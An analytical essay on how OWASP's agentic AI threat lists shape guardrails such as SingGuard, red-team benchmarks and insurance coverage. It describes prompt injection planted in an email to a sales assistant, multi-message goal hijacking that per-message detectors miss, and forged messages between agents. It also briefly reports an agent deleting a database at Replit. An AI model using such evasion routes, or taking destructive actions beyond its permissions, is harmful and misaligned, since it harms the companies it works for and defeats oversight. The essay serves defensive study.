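*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how a list can influence a product. NSFA stands for "Not-Secure-For-Agents". The team, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, first surveyed three OWASP documents: the 2025 LLM Top 10, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, and the Agentic Top 10. From these they derived a scheme with 7 domains, 28 risks and 185 variants.

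The variants then determined what the guardrail learned, because the training data covered only threats in the scheme. The team used 74 open language models to write examples, labelled the examples, and trained the guardrail to recognise the risky ones.

Li and colleagues then checked their scheme against the same three documents:

| OWASP document | Entries covered | What the scheme leaves out |
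|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | 8 of 10 | Supply chain, misinformation |
| *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* | 8 of 17 | Mainly threats to groups of agents, and problems of system design and governance |
| Agentic Top 10 | 6 of 10 | Supply chain, communication between agents, cascading failures, rogue agents |

This check, presented as a validation, is partly circular because a scheme drawn from OWASP's lists should match them well even if they miss something important. Checking the scheme against recorded incidents would have been more informative.

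"Covered" also overstates the protection, because an entry counts as covered if at least some of its cases leave signs in text. ASI03 counts as covered, but the guardrail couldn't have detected the thieves who used stolen Drift tokens, since they never sent the model a message. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would prevent at least some cases under five of the six covered entries. The guardrail therefore helps mainly against attacks that rely on planted text.

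Its test results are good. The usual measure for such detectors is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama Guard 3, a popular guardrail for harmful content, caught only 52.5% of the attacks (recall) in the team's test of user requests, though 95.1% of its alerts were correct (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 67.7%. All four SingGuard models scored at least 94%.

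The team also trained small add-on detectors for Llama Guard 3, one for each domain. These raised its recall to 94.1% and its F1 score to 85.2%, which implies that precision fell to about 78%, so roughly one alert in five was false. Nearly half the messages in the test were attacks. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary use, so a higher proportion of alerts would be false.

Li and colleagues wrote the scheme, the training data and two of the three tests, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The third test draws on five public benchmarks, and their largest model scored 91.3% on it. But they kept only the attacks that a reader could recognise from a single message and that fitted one of their categories. They also took the planted instructions out of the surrounding emails and tool results, whereas a real guardrail would have to find them among ordinary text.

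### Why one message isn't enough

SingGuard checks one user request or model response at a time, without using earlier ones. This design makes it fast (about 50 milliseconds in its quicker mode) and easy to add to almost any system. It also explains most of the missing entries.

Suppose an attacker wants the price list and sends the sales assistant two messages. In the first, the attacker asks it to note a new address for a supplier's pricing contact. A week later, the attacker asks it to send the current prices to the usual contact. Either message could come from an honest supplier, so a detector that blocked them would also block normal business. Only the combination is evidence of an attack, so a detector that checks each message separately misses it. Li and colleagues call this gradual goal hijacking and exclude it from their scope.

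The other omissions have different causes:

- **A forged message between agents** can contain exactly the same words as a genuine one. A detector that sees only the words must give both the same answer. The receiving agent needs proof of who sent the message.
- **A cascading failure** can look normal at every step, from one agent's wrong figure to the next agent's decision to use it.
- **A tampered software package** can run without producing any text for the guardrail to read.

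The original attack on the sales assistant is also hard to catch, because the planted order was in an email and not in the saleswoman's request. SingGuard relies on its check of the model's response to catch such attacks. That check looks for dangerous commands, code or attack instructions, and for leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys, but a price list fits neither category. The company could also run the request detector on every incoming email, which might catch the hidden paragraph, but this would go beyond the setup that Li and colleagues describe.

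Running 50,000 add-on detectors instead of 5 takes only 9 milliseconds longer, so a vendor could easily add one for a new category called "Cascading Failures" in response to a customer's checklist. That detector would still receive only one message at a time, so it couldn't detect a fault spreading through ten agents.

This limit applies to detectors that check one message at a time, but not to all guardrails. Other teams have built guardrails that examine the whole sequence of an agent's actions. FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking defence, avoids part of the problem because it checks where data came from rather than what it looks like.

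### Testing one category at a time

Testers also use the lists as templates. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends a set of tests for each Top 10 entry. To build each set, testers would write starting prompts, vary them by paraphrasing, translating or disguising them, and define what counts as a failure. This gives a new team a starting point and stops it from spending all its time on the attack it knows best. Chang and colleagues, who otherwise find OWASP's lists too narrow, credit them with turning scattered research into "accessible, testable categories".

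But real attacks combine categories. Ten entries can form

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

pairs, and a suite with one set of tests per entry needn't try any of them. Most of the incidents to which Kumar and colleagues gave ASI codes had more than one, partly because some attacks have several stages. A company might find that its assistant resists planted orders and handles its memory safely in separate tests, then discover that a planted order can reach the assistant through a note saved the week before.

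Some benchmarks follow an attack through several steps. AgentDojo, for example, checks the state of the simulated office or bank after the agent has finished, so a test can begin with planted text and end with a payment. Its tests aren't organised by OWASP entry, and a single success rate doesn't show which stage of the attack a defence failed to stop.

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* proposes combining the two approaches. Testers would use OWASP's categories to generate attacks, then measure the results along defined paths through the system, such as a poisoned instruction file in a programming project or a task handed to a rogue agent. Developers would repeat the tests whenever they changed the model or its instructions, and could block a release if the failure rate for any type of attack rose by more than two percentage points. The benchmark is only a plan, and the paper has no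 results showing that it finds more problems than tests organised by category.

Accidents are a larger gap. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to produce 1,054 cases, all of which involve an attacker. In their registry, 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker harmed a real person or organisation. Only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and private reports to vendors involved actual harm.

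This doesn't mean that accidents are more dangerous than attacks, because an accident usually becomes public after it hurts someone, while researchers publish attacks that they stopped before anyone got hurt. It does show that a perfect score on InjecAgent wouldn't measure a company's risk of a failure like the deleted database at Replit. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing agents without an attacker, by changing their workloads, permissions and recovery conditions. OWASP's Agentic Top 10 didn't cause this gap, since InjecAgent is older.

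### What a name changes in an insurance policy

Threat names matter most directly in insurance, where the description of a loss can determine who pays for it. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, including all ten from the Agentic Top 10, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or add-ons for AI, six older types of policy, and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

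They found a public position for 461 combinations:

| Position | Combinations | What it means for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 (52.7%) | The insurer names the threat, or uses a term broad enough to include it |
| Silent | 127 (27.5%) | The policy neither includes nor excludes it, so a claim depends on disputed wording |
| Excluded | 91 (19.7%) | The insurer has said that it won't pay |

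Suppose the company with the sales assistant has an ordinary cyber policy that covers unauthorised access to its computers. The attacker never logged in and only sent an email, which the assistant had permission to read. The company would argue that this was still unauthorised access, but the insurer might disagree. A policy that named prompt injection or "AI agent failure" would give the company a much stronger basis for a claim.

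Labelling an incident as an AI threat can also weaken a customer's insurance claim. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Leung and colleagues counted it as applying to only three threats, but they warn that a broad reading could cover many more. They also say that an incident like the Drift token theft could count as a cyber event, an AI agent failure or an excluded event, depending on which policy the company claims under.

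These figures reflect insurers' marketing more than their policies. If an insurer's website said a product covered hallucination, the coders marked that coverage as affirmative without seeing the policy. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the affirmative share as an upper limit.

No insurance product in the study explicitly covers or excludes the "lethal trifecta", Willison's term for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, though insurers do name several of the losses it makes possible. Leung and colleagues think this is roughly right, because a company should remove one of the three features before it looks for insurance. They would like insurers to ask about the combination when deciding whom to insure and on what terms.

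Some insurers already consult OWASP's lists when they assess customers, according to Leung and colleagues. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its claimed controls exist. A form with ten ticked entries doesn't solve that problem, and a customer with weak controls has an incentive to tick them anyway.

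Insurance cover doesn't seem to match the incident record either. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world diverges from its training data, but the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Incident databases would probably miss drift because it is gradual and private, but the mismatch for deepfakes is harder to explain this way. Insurers haven't published enough claims data to show whether named categories have improved pricing or reduced losses.

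### Benefits and costs

The evidence for the lists' effects varies a lot in quality:

| Claimed effect | Best support | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit:** a budget for AI security | Company acquisitions and a growing product directory | Opinion about what caused them |
| **Benefit:** common terms in contracts | Insurers' public descriptions of what they cover | Case evidence |
| **Benefit:** training for newcomers | Talks and guides organised around the entries | Case evidence |
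| **Benefit:** better detection of listed attacks | SingGuard's scores, mostly on its makers' own tests | Measurement |
| **Cost:** box-ticking | Lawyers' expectations and vendors' claims to cover all ten | Opinion |
| **Cost:** one product per entry | A directory that buyers can sort by entry, with no purchase data | Opinion |
| **Cost:** neglect of some failures | Threats missing from SingGuard and InjecAgent | Measurement of what the tools leave out |

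The lists plausibly help with training. RunAs Radio's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications with Will Velida* (2026), a podcast episode for IT staff, used the list to introduce the risks of agents. Trent's *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026) turns each entry into controls, signs to watch for and checks for managers, and combines them with the agencies' advice. A newcomer would learn useful things from either. But these examples only show that people teach from the list, and a test of what their students do differently would be better evidence.

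Box-ticking is plausible for similar reasons, and it has not been measured any better. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to rise and advises organisations to build "defensible records" of how they reduced their risks. For its record, the company could fill in a table with a control beside each of the ten entries without changing what the sales assistant can read or send. But writing "none" beside an entry might also embarrass someone into adding a control.

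The evidence that companies will buy a separate product for each entry is weaker than the directory suggests. Microsoft says its toolkit covers all ten entries, so vendors may find it easier to sell bundles. A company that buys a bundle could still have the same underlying problem if the product watches for ten kinds of attack but doesn't change the agent's permissions.

Neglect is the drawback with the best evidence, and it affects even threats that the list names, although critics usually worry about failures it leaves out. Li and colleagues left four Agentic Top 10 entries out of SingGuard because one message can't reveal them. OWASP can draw attention to cascading failures by giving them a code, but developers will still find it easier to build for threats they can detect in a piece of text.

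A large company could compare the two approaches that the cyber agencies recommend. It could give the Agentic Top 10 to half of its agent teams, chosen at random, and have the other half start from the losses they most want to prevent. Outside testers would then attack all the agents without knowing which method each team used. The company would measure how many attacks caused harm, how much each team spent, and how many successful attacks a single change in permissions would have stopped.
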